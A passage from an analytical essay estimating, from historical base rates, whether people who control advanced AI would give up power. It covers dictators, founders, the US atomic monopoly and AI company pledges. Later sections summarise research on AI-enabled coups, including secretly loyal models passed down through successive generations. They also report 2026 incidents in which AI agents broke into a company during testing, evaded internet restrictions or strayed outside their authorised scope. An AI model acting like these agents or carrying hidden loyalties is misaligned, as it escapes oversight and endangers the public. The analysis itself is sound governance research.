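Tanzania meets the first condition and probably the third. It is weaker on the second, because donors were pressing for new policies, though not clearly for a new president. On the fourth, Nyerere stayed head of the party for five years, but Mwinyi's agreement with the International Monetary Fund suggests Nyerere could not or would not control the government.

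Bhutan comes closer to being a counterexample. The king was healthy, popular and obeyed, and he argued for elections that many of the future voters didn't want. But Bhutan may not meet the fourth condition, because his son took the throne and loyal politicians won the election. The king may also have been acting on a danger he saw in Nepal and Sikkim. Bhutan is good evidence that a ruler can give up most of his power when nobody is in a position to make him, unless a distant danger of that sort counts as a credible threat. By that standard, hardly any monarch of the past century could serve as a counterexample.

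Neither case shows what happens when p is zero. The king of Bhutan needed India's goodwill, and Nyerere needed soldiers who would obey him. Both also seem to have valued the respect of the people around them, which a ruler can lose even if nobody can remove him.

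## Nuclear monopoly and company founders

Controlling a powerful technology may be less like ruling a country than like owning a new weapon or running a new company. This section therefore examines the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other state had atomic bombs, and people who found companies. The American case is mostly about a country not using its advantage, while founders who give up power give up a job or the extra votes that protect it.

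### The American atomic monopoly

The monopoly lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The official count is in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher number for every year.

| Year | Official count | Gartner |
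|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The counts may differ because early bombs were stored as parts, so someone had to decide what counted as a bomb. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. About a month after Hiroshima, air force planners had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, but by the official count the United States didn't have 123 until 1949.

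Few people knew how small the arsenal was. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Congress could have refused to declare war, but most of its members couldn't judge what the president was able to do with the bomb.

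Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, or attacking an enemy before it could strike the United States, was widespread after 1945. Attacking first went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was blunter. In a January 1946 memo, he wrote that a realistic United States would not let any country it didn't fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to do so.

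President Harry Truman never adopted preventive war, but his government tried to benefit from the bomb without using it. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make Soviet diplomats more flexible at a conference in London in September 1945, but it didn't. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, though the planes sent to Britain had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The blockade lasted another ten months.

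### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, offered to end the American nuclear monopoly. Under his plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the weapons before any controls began. It also objected to inspections and to losing its veto, and the talks reached a deadlock.

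If the Baruch Plan had worked, the United States would have given up its bombs in exchange for near certainty that no rival could build any. American scientists would still have known how to make them, and the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project before the Americans gave up anything. Some people suspected that the officials who drafted the first version expected it to fail and wanted public support for keeping the monopoly. That is hard to prove, and it fits Baruch better than the drafters, since he added the rule against vetoes, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to reject.

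The generosity of the offer also depends on how long the Americans expected their monopoly to last. Many scientists thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb within about five years, while Groves spoke of up to twenty. A country gives up little by surrendering a monopoly that will soon end anyway, as does a dying president who resigns. But few officials acted as if the monopoly would end soon. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the Soviet test surprised everyone, including people whose forecasts had been roughly right.

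### Restraint or weakness

Historians give four main reasons why Truman didn't exploit the US nuclear monopoly further: too few bombs, the size of the Soviet army, public opinion and moral doubt.

The shortage of bombs is a convincing explanation for American restraint in 1946 and 1947. Even later, American officers doubted that they had enough. In May 1949 the Harmon report, a secret military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. Yet the shortage was partly a choice. By the official count, the United States built seven bombs in 1946, four in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Its reactors had technical problems, but a government determined to dominate the world would probably have tried harder to fix them.

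Even without a bomb, the Soviet Union had considerable capacity to resist. It could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe, and the Harmon report concluded that bombing wouldn't seriously impair the army's ability to advance. According to the lecture notes *sword and shield*, Stalin cut the army from 12 million soldiers in 1945 to a little over 3 million in 1947, but by then the United States had only about 1.5 million.

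American voters had helped create that imbalance, because they wanted the troops home. A preventive war would have required a president to call them up again to attack a recent ally. Public opinion is a good explanation for why there was no large war, but a weaker one for why Truman didn't make harsher threats in private.

Pauly (2010), in *Containing the Atom*, puts more weight on deliberate restraint. He argues that armies have usually gone on using new weapons that worked, so American policy-makers had to work hard against precedent to establish a tradition of not using the bomb. Truman's words partly support this. On 10 August 1945 he told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, saying that they weren't ordinary military weapons.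 But two months later he told advisers that he would use them again if he had to.

The years just after the monopoly help to separate these explanations. The official US stockpile reached 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, when the Soviet Union had far fewer, but the United States still didn't use them in the Korean War. Scarcity can't explain that, though moral doubt or fear of a wider war might.

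Before 1948, the United States probably refrained from using its nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union mostly because it was too weak, with restraint mattering more after that. An American government that tried would have faced an army it couldn't stop, nervous allies and its own voters, so its power was far from unchecked. The United States also kept its advantage and only declined to use it. This happened once, under one president, and nobody can say whether another president would have done the same with the same bombs.

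### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel (which has never confirmed it), India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. Of these, only South Africa has given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up weapons, but they had inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

| Group | States | Gave up all their weapons | Rate |
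|---|---|---|---|
| Built their own | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Inherited Soviet weapons, apart from Russia | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Both groups | 13 | 4 | 31% |

The combined 31 per cent is misleading because the two groups faced such different choices. Of the ten states that built their own weapons, one gave them up, a rate of 10 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 40. Those ten states have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years in total, so the yearly rate is about 0.2 per cent. That is a fifth of the yearly rate of voluntary retirement among the dictators in the American Foreign Policy Council's table, although a rate based on one event could easily be several times too high or too low.

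South Africa had six finished nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to dismantle them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told parliament about the programme only in 1993. The public couldn't object because it didn't know about the decision, and the armed forces obeyed. No foreign state forced him, though his country badly wanted an end to sanctions.

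The bombs had also become less useful to South Africa, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk was about to negotiate with the African National Congress, which was likely to win any free election, and some critics suspect that he didn't want the party to inherit the bombs. South Africa did disarm when it could have kept the weapons for at least a few more years, but the white government would soon have had to hand them to its opponents.

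The three states that inherited Soviet weapons had less to give up, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400, and Belarus 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Ukraine might eventually have gained full control of some warheads, but at great expense and against Russian and American opposition. It agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, aid, and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. The last warheads had left the three countries by the end of 1996.

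Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have prevented this, because Ukraine never had working control of them. But the invasion gives any government considering disarmament a reason to distrust promises made in return.

Counting states that stopped before they had a nuclear weapon would give a higher rate. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya all worked towards one or seriously explored doing so. But these governments gave up only a project, often because the United States pressed them. They are closer to generals who decided not to attempt a coup than to rulers who resigned.

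### How founders lose the top job

There are many more cases of company founders. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When their companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and in the fourth year 40 per cent still held the post. Fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public.

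Wasserman writes in *The Founder's Dilemma* that four out of five entrepreneurs are forced to step down, and that most are shocked when investors insist on it. He presumably means four out of five of those who left, since otherwise almost nobody in his data could have gone by choice. If the same share applied in the first three years, about 10 per cent of all the founders in his data, or some 21 people, stepped down willingly in that time and 40 per cent did so under pressure.

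Founders could lose their posts even when their companies were doing well. In an earlier study of 202 internet firms, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, Wasserman proposed that finishing the product and raising each round of money make the founder more likely to be replaced. He notes in a talk published as STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024) that founders celebrate both milestones. A company with a finished product needs someone who can sell it, and each new investor may gain a say in who runs the company. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found the same pattern for fundraising across several industries, though founders were more likely to keep the post if the top managers had specialised technical knowledge.

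Whether the founder leaves therefore depends heavily on who else has power. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* cites earlier research showing that companies financed by venture capital replace their founders much more often than companies where outside investors have little control. Venture capitalists often sit on the board and decide whether the company gets its next round of money, so they can remove a founder lawfully and fairly easily. Most of the founders Wasserman studied were closer to Dutch prime ministers, whom others can lawfully remove, than to dictators.

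Founders who step down willingly may still keep a good deal of influence. The business magazine Entrepreneur reports that founders who leave voluntarily stay on the board 96 per cent of the time and take another executive role 37 per cent of the time. If those figures are right, the usual willing exit resembles that of Lee Kuan Yew, who stayed in Singapore's cabinet after stepping down as prime minister.

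### Giving up extra votes

Some founders protect their control with dual-class shares. The public buys shares that carry one vote each, or none, while the founder keeps shares that typically carry ten. A founder can then own a small part of the company and still win every shareholder vote. More than 40 per cent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had dual-class shares. Marco Mari has written on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about founder control at Anthropic, an AI company preparing to list.

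A company can later convert all its shares to one vote each, which researchers call unification. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, identified about 1,150 American firms that had dual-class shares at some point between 1971 and 2022. About 350 of them, or 30 per cent, unified. That total doesn't separate voluntary conversions from those required by a time limit.

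Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2020), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, come closer to counting choices. About 20 per cent of their companies unified their share classes within nine years of listing. They classify all of these unifications as voluntary, because the company itself started the process, and the shareholders who lost their extra votes almost never received compensation. If no company had left the data for other reasons, 20 per cent in nine years would be about 2.4 per cent a year, more than double the rate at which the Council's dictators retired voluntarily. The true yearly rate is probably a little higher, because some companies failed or were acquired before they could unify.

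Calling these changes voluntary overstates how freely the holders gave up their votes. A company can start unifying its share classes because its investors are complaining, and companies that planned to sell new shares were more likely to unify, since buyers pay less for shares with fewer votes. Not all the people who gave up votes were founders. Of the companies whose founders Cremers and colleagues could trace, only 51 per cent still had a founder as a director or executive at listing.

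Giving up extra votes also doesn't always mean giving up control. One year after listing, the controlling shareholders in the study owned an average of 49.9 per cent of the company and had about 66 per cent of the votes. With one vote per share they would still have had almost half the votes, which is usually enough to win because many small shareholders don't vote. Nine years after listing, they owned about 38 per cent and had about 65 per cent of the votes, so switching to one vote per share would have ended their majority.

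That may be why unifications peaked three to five years after listing. Companies were also less likely to unify when the gap between votes and ownership was large. Kim and colleagues found that in companies where both kinds of share trade, the extra price buyers pay for a vote rises as the company gets older, which suggests that control becomes more valuable to its holder. These results fit the idea, suggested by Washington's conduct at Newburgh, that people find it easier to give up power before they have much to lose.

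Researchers disagree about whether a founder gains by merging a company's two share classes into one. Cremers and colleagues found that the market value of companies that unified their shares rose relative to their assets in the year of the change. Kim and colleagues found that this ratio fell at first, compared with companies that kept both classes. If unification usually raises the share price, a founder with a large stake may be making a good trade, and the decision is weak evidence of restraint.

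### Time limits on founders' votes

Some company charters contain a sunset provision, which ends the extra votes after a set period or after a particular event. Jenkins (2025), summarising research by Minerva Analytics, reports that almost four-fifths of 259 American dual-class companies had at least one. In 120 companies, a provision takes effect when the founder's stake falls below some level, while 24 had a time limit. (Jenkins also reports six limits of seven years or less and 28 longer ones, which would make 34.) Only the time limits resemble a presidential term limit, and on either count at most about 13 per cent of the companies had one.

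ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures* reports that most sunset provisions at smaller listed companies take effect when the founder leaves management or the board. These provisions do not limit how long a founder can hold power, because he keeps his extra votes for as long as he stays.

When founders face a real limit on their control, some try to extend that control, as some presidents do. *Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) mentions two companies, Yelp and Evo Payments, where the limits took effect. A third, the advertising company The Trade Desk, extended its founder's control with the approval of a Delaware court. Berger's law firm represented that founder, which is relevant to the paper's proposal that charters set out in advance how to extend founders' voting control. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies reached a time limit and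 what each one did, so the figure for presidents, 26 per cent of whose expiring terms led to an attempt to stay, has no equivalent for founders.

Facebook had no time limit to extend, but in 2016 it planned to issue shares without votes so that Mark Zuckerberg could give most of his fortune to philanthropy and still control the company. He was apparently more willing to give up the money than the votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 to settle the case.

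### Founders whom nobody could outvote

Founders who hold a majority of the votes come closest to unchecked power. In *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman (2023) argue that a substantial number of founders with strong voting rights have still resigned under pressure because of poor results, legal trouble, or anger among employees and the public. They say the exact frequency is hard to quantify.

Adam Neumann, who co-founded the office company WeWork, had enough votes in 2019 to dismiss the board. That September, his plan to list the company collapsed after investors read about its losses and his dealings with it. No shareholder could outvote him, but WeWork was running out of cash and he needed other people's money to keep it operating. Its largest investor, SoftBank, wanted him gone. He resigned as chief executive and later reduced his voting power, in return for a package that newspapers valued at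 up to $1.7 billion.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin left their executive posts at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019. Alphabet was highly profitable, and nobody could force them out. But they kept just over half the votes and could still replace the board that oversees their successor.

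## Which record applies to those who control advanced AI

Nobody has yet held power through AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials, so there is no record of how often such people give it up. A forecaster has to use the rate from another group, and the forecast depends heavily on which group is chosen. About 7 per cent of the dictators in Thorsen's data left voluntarily, while roughly half of the presidents who reached a term limit outside the strongest democracies made no recorded attempt to stay. The founder of an AI company who used its systems to take over a state would belong to both the founder and dictator groups.

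### One case, many groups

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Even if both figures are correct, his doctor still doesn't know whether to send him there.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. Smith belongs to many groups, his chances change with the group, and nothing in the counts shows which group to use. Hájek answers that Smith has no single probability of recovering in Madeira, but one given that he is English, another given that he has tuberculosis, and a third given both. That removes the puzzle about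 what his chances "really" are, but Hájek concedes that the doctor must still decide which of the three to act on.

The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. Smith's doctor would look for English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. For advanced AI, the matching group would be people who could run an army and a government without other people's help, but that group has no members.

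*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when many predictions are made at once, purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing a reference class, although they can't solve it for one individual. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings predicted claims well and drop the rest. Someone forecasting how the first person to control advanced AI will behave has one prediction to make, and may learn too late whether it was right.

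### Four features of a holder's position

If we can't choose between the records from the counts alone, knowing why people kept or gave up power may narrow the choice. Four factors seem to have mattered: how much the holder needed other people's cooperation, how dangerous it was to give up power, whether age or death would end the holder's power anyway, and whether rivals outside the holder's control could resist.

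| Holder | Need for cooperation | Danger of leaving | Exit through age or death | Outside rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | High: soldiers and officials | Often high | Yes | Foreign states, exiles, rebels |
| Term-limited presidents | High: party, legislature, voters | Low in strong democracies, higher elsewhere | A fixed date usually comes first | Opposition parties |
| Founders with extra votes | High: staff, investors, customers | Low | Yes | Competing companies |
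| United States, 1945–49 | High: troops, allies, voters | A rival might build the bomb | Not for the state | The Soviet army |
| Head of an AI company today | High: staff, investors, chip suppliers | Low | Yes | Other AI companies and several states |
| Someone whose AI can replace soldiers and staff | Low | Uncertain | Yes, but the AI might keep pursuing the holder's aims | Depends on the size of the lead |

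The head of an AI company today looks much like any other founder. Someone whose AI can replace soldiers and staff doesn't closely match any earlier group, because all of those groups needed a great deal of cooperation from other people. The nearest comparisons are dictators, for how they hold power, and the United States during its atomic monopoly, for the kind of advantage it had.

Age matters because some dictators retired only in old age, and the heads of the leading AI companies are mostly decades younger than those dictators were when they retired. Personal rule has also always ended by the ruler's death at the latest. Forethought raises the possibility that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely, in which case even the ruler's death might not return power to anyone else.

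### How far the weights move the estimate

A forecaster who can't choose one group might average several. If group i has rate rᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the estimate is the sum of wᵢrᵢ. Take four rates from the record:

- 7 per cent for dictators who left voluntarily
- 50 per cent for presidents outside the strongest democracies who didn't try to stay
- 20 per cent for dual-class companies that ended extra votes within nine years
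- 10 per cent for states that built nuclear weapons and gave them up

| Weights (dictators, presidents, companies, nuclear states) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 22% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 13% |
| 10, 70, 10, 10 | 39% |
| 10, 10, 70, 10 | 21% |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 15% |

Two careful people could therefore use the same history and report 13 and 39 per cent, mostly because they give the presidents different weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from dictators to presidents raises the estimate by 4.3 points. The presidents deserve the least weight when the question is about unchecked power, since most of those who obeyed probably faced working checks. Leaving them out and weighting the other three groups equally gives 12 per cent.

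Even that figure mixes unlike cases, because a ruler who retires gives up far more than a company that changes its share structure. Over ten years, the yearly rates found earlier imply a chance of about 10 per cent that a dictator will retire voluntarily, 22 per cent that a company will give up its extra votes, and 2 per cent that a nuclear state will disarm. The ranking also depends on the unit, since nuclear states look slightly more willing than dictators when counted per holder but far less willing when counted per year.

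A more serious limitation is that a weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest rates included in it. No choice of weights can produce an estimate below 7 per cent from these four rates. If the true rate for someone whom nobody can resist is 1 per cent, or 60 per cent, this method can't produce it. The weighted average shows how much a forecast depends on a judgement of similarity, but it can't correct for a feature that all the past groups lack.

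### When soldiers and staff can be replaced

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. According to the paper, people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and employees have exposed wrongdoing by their companies.

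One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they made it obvious to Congress and the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned ten months later. If an AI system had carried out the order at once, Nixon would have met no resistance, and Congress and the public would have had no refusals to alert them.

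The three researchers describe several ways of getting such obedience. The most open is for a leader to demand it. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, while the threat of war pushes the armed forces to deploy them quickly. Developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. The robots might then follow orders that amounted to a coup, without needing any training for one.

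AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The chief executive of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, until the army was using a system loyal to him. Today this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because people still do much of the technical work. It would become easier as AI took over that work, unless methods for detecting hidden loyalties improved as quickly.

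A small group might instead keep the most capable systems to itself. Forethought uses an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations of computing power per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. If AI matches the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. These workers would not sleep or leak to journalists, and even a million of them would be a large workforce for a conspiracy.

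Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue about what people could do and make no claim about how many would want to. They do give a reason for hope, which is that existing leaders may accept clear rules against personal loyalty to prevent a future tyranny, and they cite Washington and later presidents who declined a third term. Those presidents' power was far from unchecked, so their example is fairly weak support.

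If past rulers left partly because other people could resist, past rates will overstate how often rulers who no longer need anyone will give up power. Without that capacity to resist, the rate would fall from 7 per cent to a little over 2 per cent if two thirds of Thorsen's voluntary departures depended on it, or to about 6 per cent if a tenth did. Nobody has measured this share. A ruler safe from overthrow would also have more years in which to retire, which would push the lifetime rate up.

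### What AI developers still need

At present, AI developers depend on many other people. They need advanced chips, and a handful of companies in a few countries control the factories and machines that make those chips. A government can block chip exports, cut off electricity or send police to a data centre. These powers are a strong check on a company that is still growing. They are a weaker check on someone who already has enough chips, since blocking new deliveries doesn't switch off the chips already installed, and weaker still on a head of state, who may command the police.

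Staff can resist too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees showed that they could overrule the people legally in charge, but they did so to restore a chief executive, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats. Like the Spanish officers who wanted to preserve Franco's system, the employees were not trying to limit a leader's power.

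Researchers' bargaining power may also be shrinking. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, says its AI model Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. The figure is Anthropic's own, and people still supervise the work, so it doesn't show that the company could do without a quarter of its researchers. But researchers' threats to resign will carry less weight if a company can continue without them.

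Competitors may be the longest-lasting check. Forethought reports that the cost of building the most advanced models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a result that first took $1 billion of computing would take about $110 million two years later. Rivals that can't afford to lead can therefore often reach the level the leader had reached a year earlier. Forethought still expects the number of leading projects to shrink, because of cost, possible government centralisation and AI that speeds up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it fully automates AI research, which would give a company four months ahead a very large advantage.

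Someone with a secure fortune and no fear of prosecution may also find it easier to leave than a dictator who expects prison. But if nobody can remove him, he will leave only if he prefers life without power, even if leaving is safe. His power could also be worth more than any dictator's, particularly if AI made one country dominant over all others.

A ruler who gave up loyal AI systems would also lose their protection, and would have to rely on other people's promises not to harm him. AI might make those promises trustworthy if it could enforce an agreement that neither side could later change, but the same technology would let a ruler make his position permanent.

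### Anthropic's promise to pause

Today's developers have nothing like unchecked power yet, but how they have treated their self-imposed limits is more direct evidence about these particular people. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

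Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons in a post that day (Anthropic, 2026): tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and no single company could easily provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

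Anthropic changed the rule before it had to obey it, much like a president who amends the constitution before his last term ends. But a term limit protects citizens whatever happens in other countries, whereas Anthropic argues that pausing alone might protect nobody, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace of development. The argument is serious, though it would justify almost any company in abandoning almost any burdensome promise. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

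Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay when it is ahead. The promise applies if the company has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, broadly one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is much closer to a promise about unchecked power than the old one, because it would take effect when Anthropic could no longer use competition as an excuse. But companies keep their best models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence of a lead. The promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

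Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can also ask for an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Employees can report breaches anonymously. These people could object to a change, and some could create difficulties for the company, but no court or regulator had to approve the removal of the original promise. Anthropic lost some trust among people who had taken the promise seriously, but it might have lost its place among the leading AI companies if it had kept it.

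Anthropic also treats its own chief executive as a possible danger. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies should have controls that stop even the chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders.

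### A delay that outsiders can't check

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He presented the essay as the second part to one from September, which had called for slower development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend), in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

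If the dates are right, the delay set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the lost time.

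Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, and it listed eleven days before the essay. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in those documents carries legal risk. Shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the pause.

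Part of the delay also served Anthropic's interests, because better security protects against theft of a model that was very expensive to build. An ordinary company with a valuable secret and new shareholders might also delay. Investors could have complained about the lost time and customers could have switched to a rival, but both also had reason to want the model protected.

Amodei wants Congress to impose limits on every leading developer. His proposals include independent testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a regulator that could block training or internal use. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become. Asking for a law that would bind your own company is some evidence of restraint, though a company near the front may also gain if everyone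 has to slow down. Similarly, the British Liberals who extended the vote in the 1880s may have believed in the reform, but they also had something to gain from it.

Among Amodei's examples, Anthropic may have sacrificed the most with Mythos, an advanced model it held back from general release between February and June 2026. He said in October that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Because Anthropic was ahead, the episode is more informative than a pause by a company that is behind, but the size of the lead is again the company's own estimate.

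### Two lists without a denominator

In the same exchange, Amodei was answering the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matched its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, gives examples from both men. Calvin's included the abandoned promise to pause, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei's included the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biological information, support for limits on chip exports, and a clash with the US defence department.

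Each man picked his examples by their outcome, so neither list shows how often Anthropic chooses restraint. Working that out would require counting roughly every occasion in a given year when the company could have gained something by taking a risk with safety. Most of those decisions never become public. Outsiders hear about a delayed launch when the company announces it, and about a reckless shortcut when something goes wrong or an employee talks, but they are unlikely to hear about a small risk that a manager quietly accepted.

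The blogger thinks that Amodei's examples had substantial costs, but that other considerations forced the company to act in several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If so, those cases resemble rulers' legal resignations, which look voluntary until a historian finds that the rulers had already lost their allies' support.

### OpenAI's structure and its pauses

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first investors. Anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would own shares in the company but no longer control it.

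Former employees, charities and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, objected. So did the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and companies there and could have gone to court. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The change went through in October 2025. It gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company, let it keep the right to appoint the company's directors, and removed the cap on investors' returns.

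OpenAI therefore kept the non-profit's control but removed the profit cap. Its leaders had proposed ending the non-profit's control, and outsiders with legal powers had defended it, so the decision to keep it is little evidence of what the leaders would have done alone. Removing the cap made it easier to raise money, and the investors who gained from the change had no reason to object.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its systems had done harm. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after another agent evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped further training and much other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of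 India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI also gave up a product launch. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Lost training time and a cancelled launch are serious losses in such a close race. But by then a company had suffered a break-in, and politicians were asking questions. Customers might also have sued over damage by a model that OpenAI knew to be unreliable. A company that cared only about profit could have made the same decision.

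### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, outside audits, and oversight by the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports the last two.

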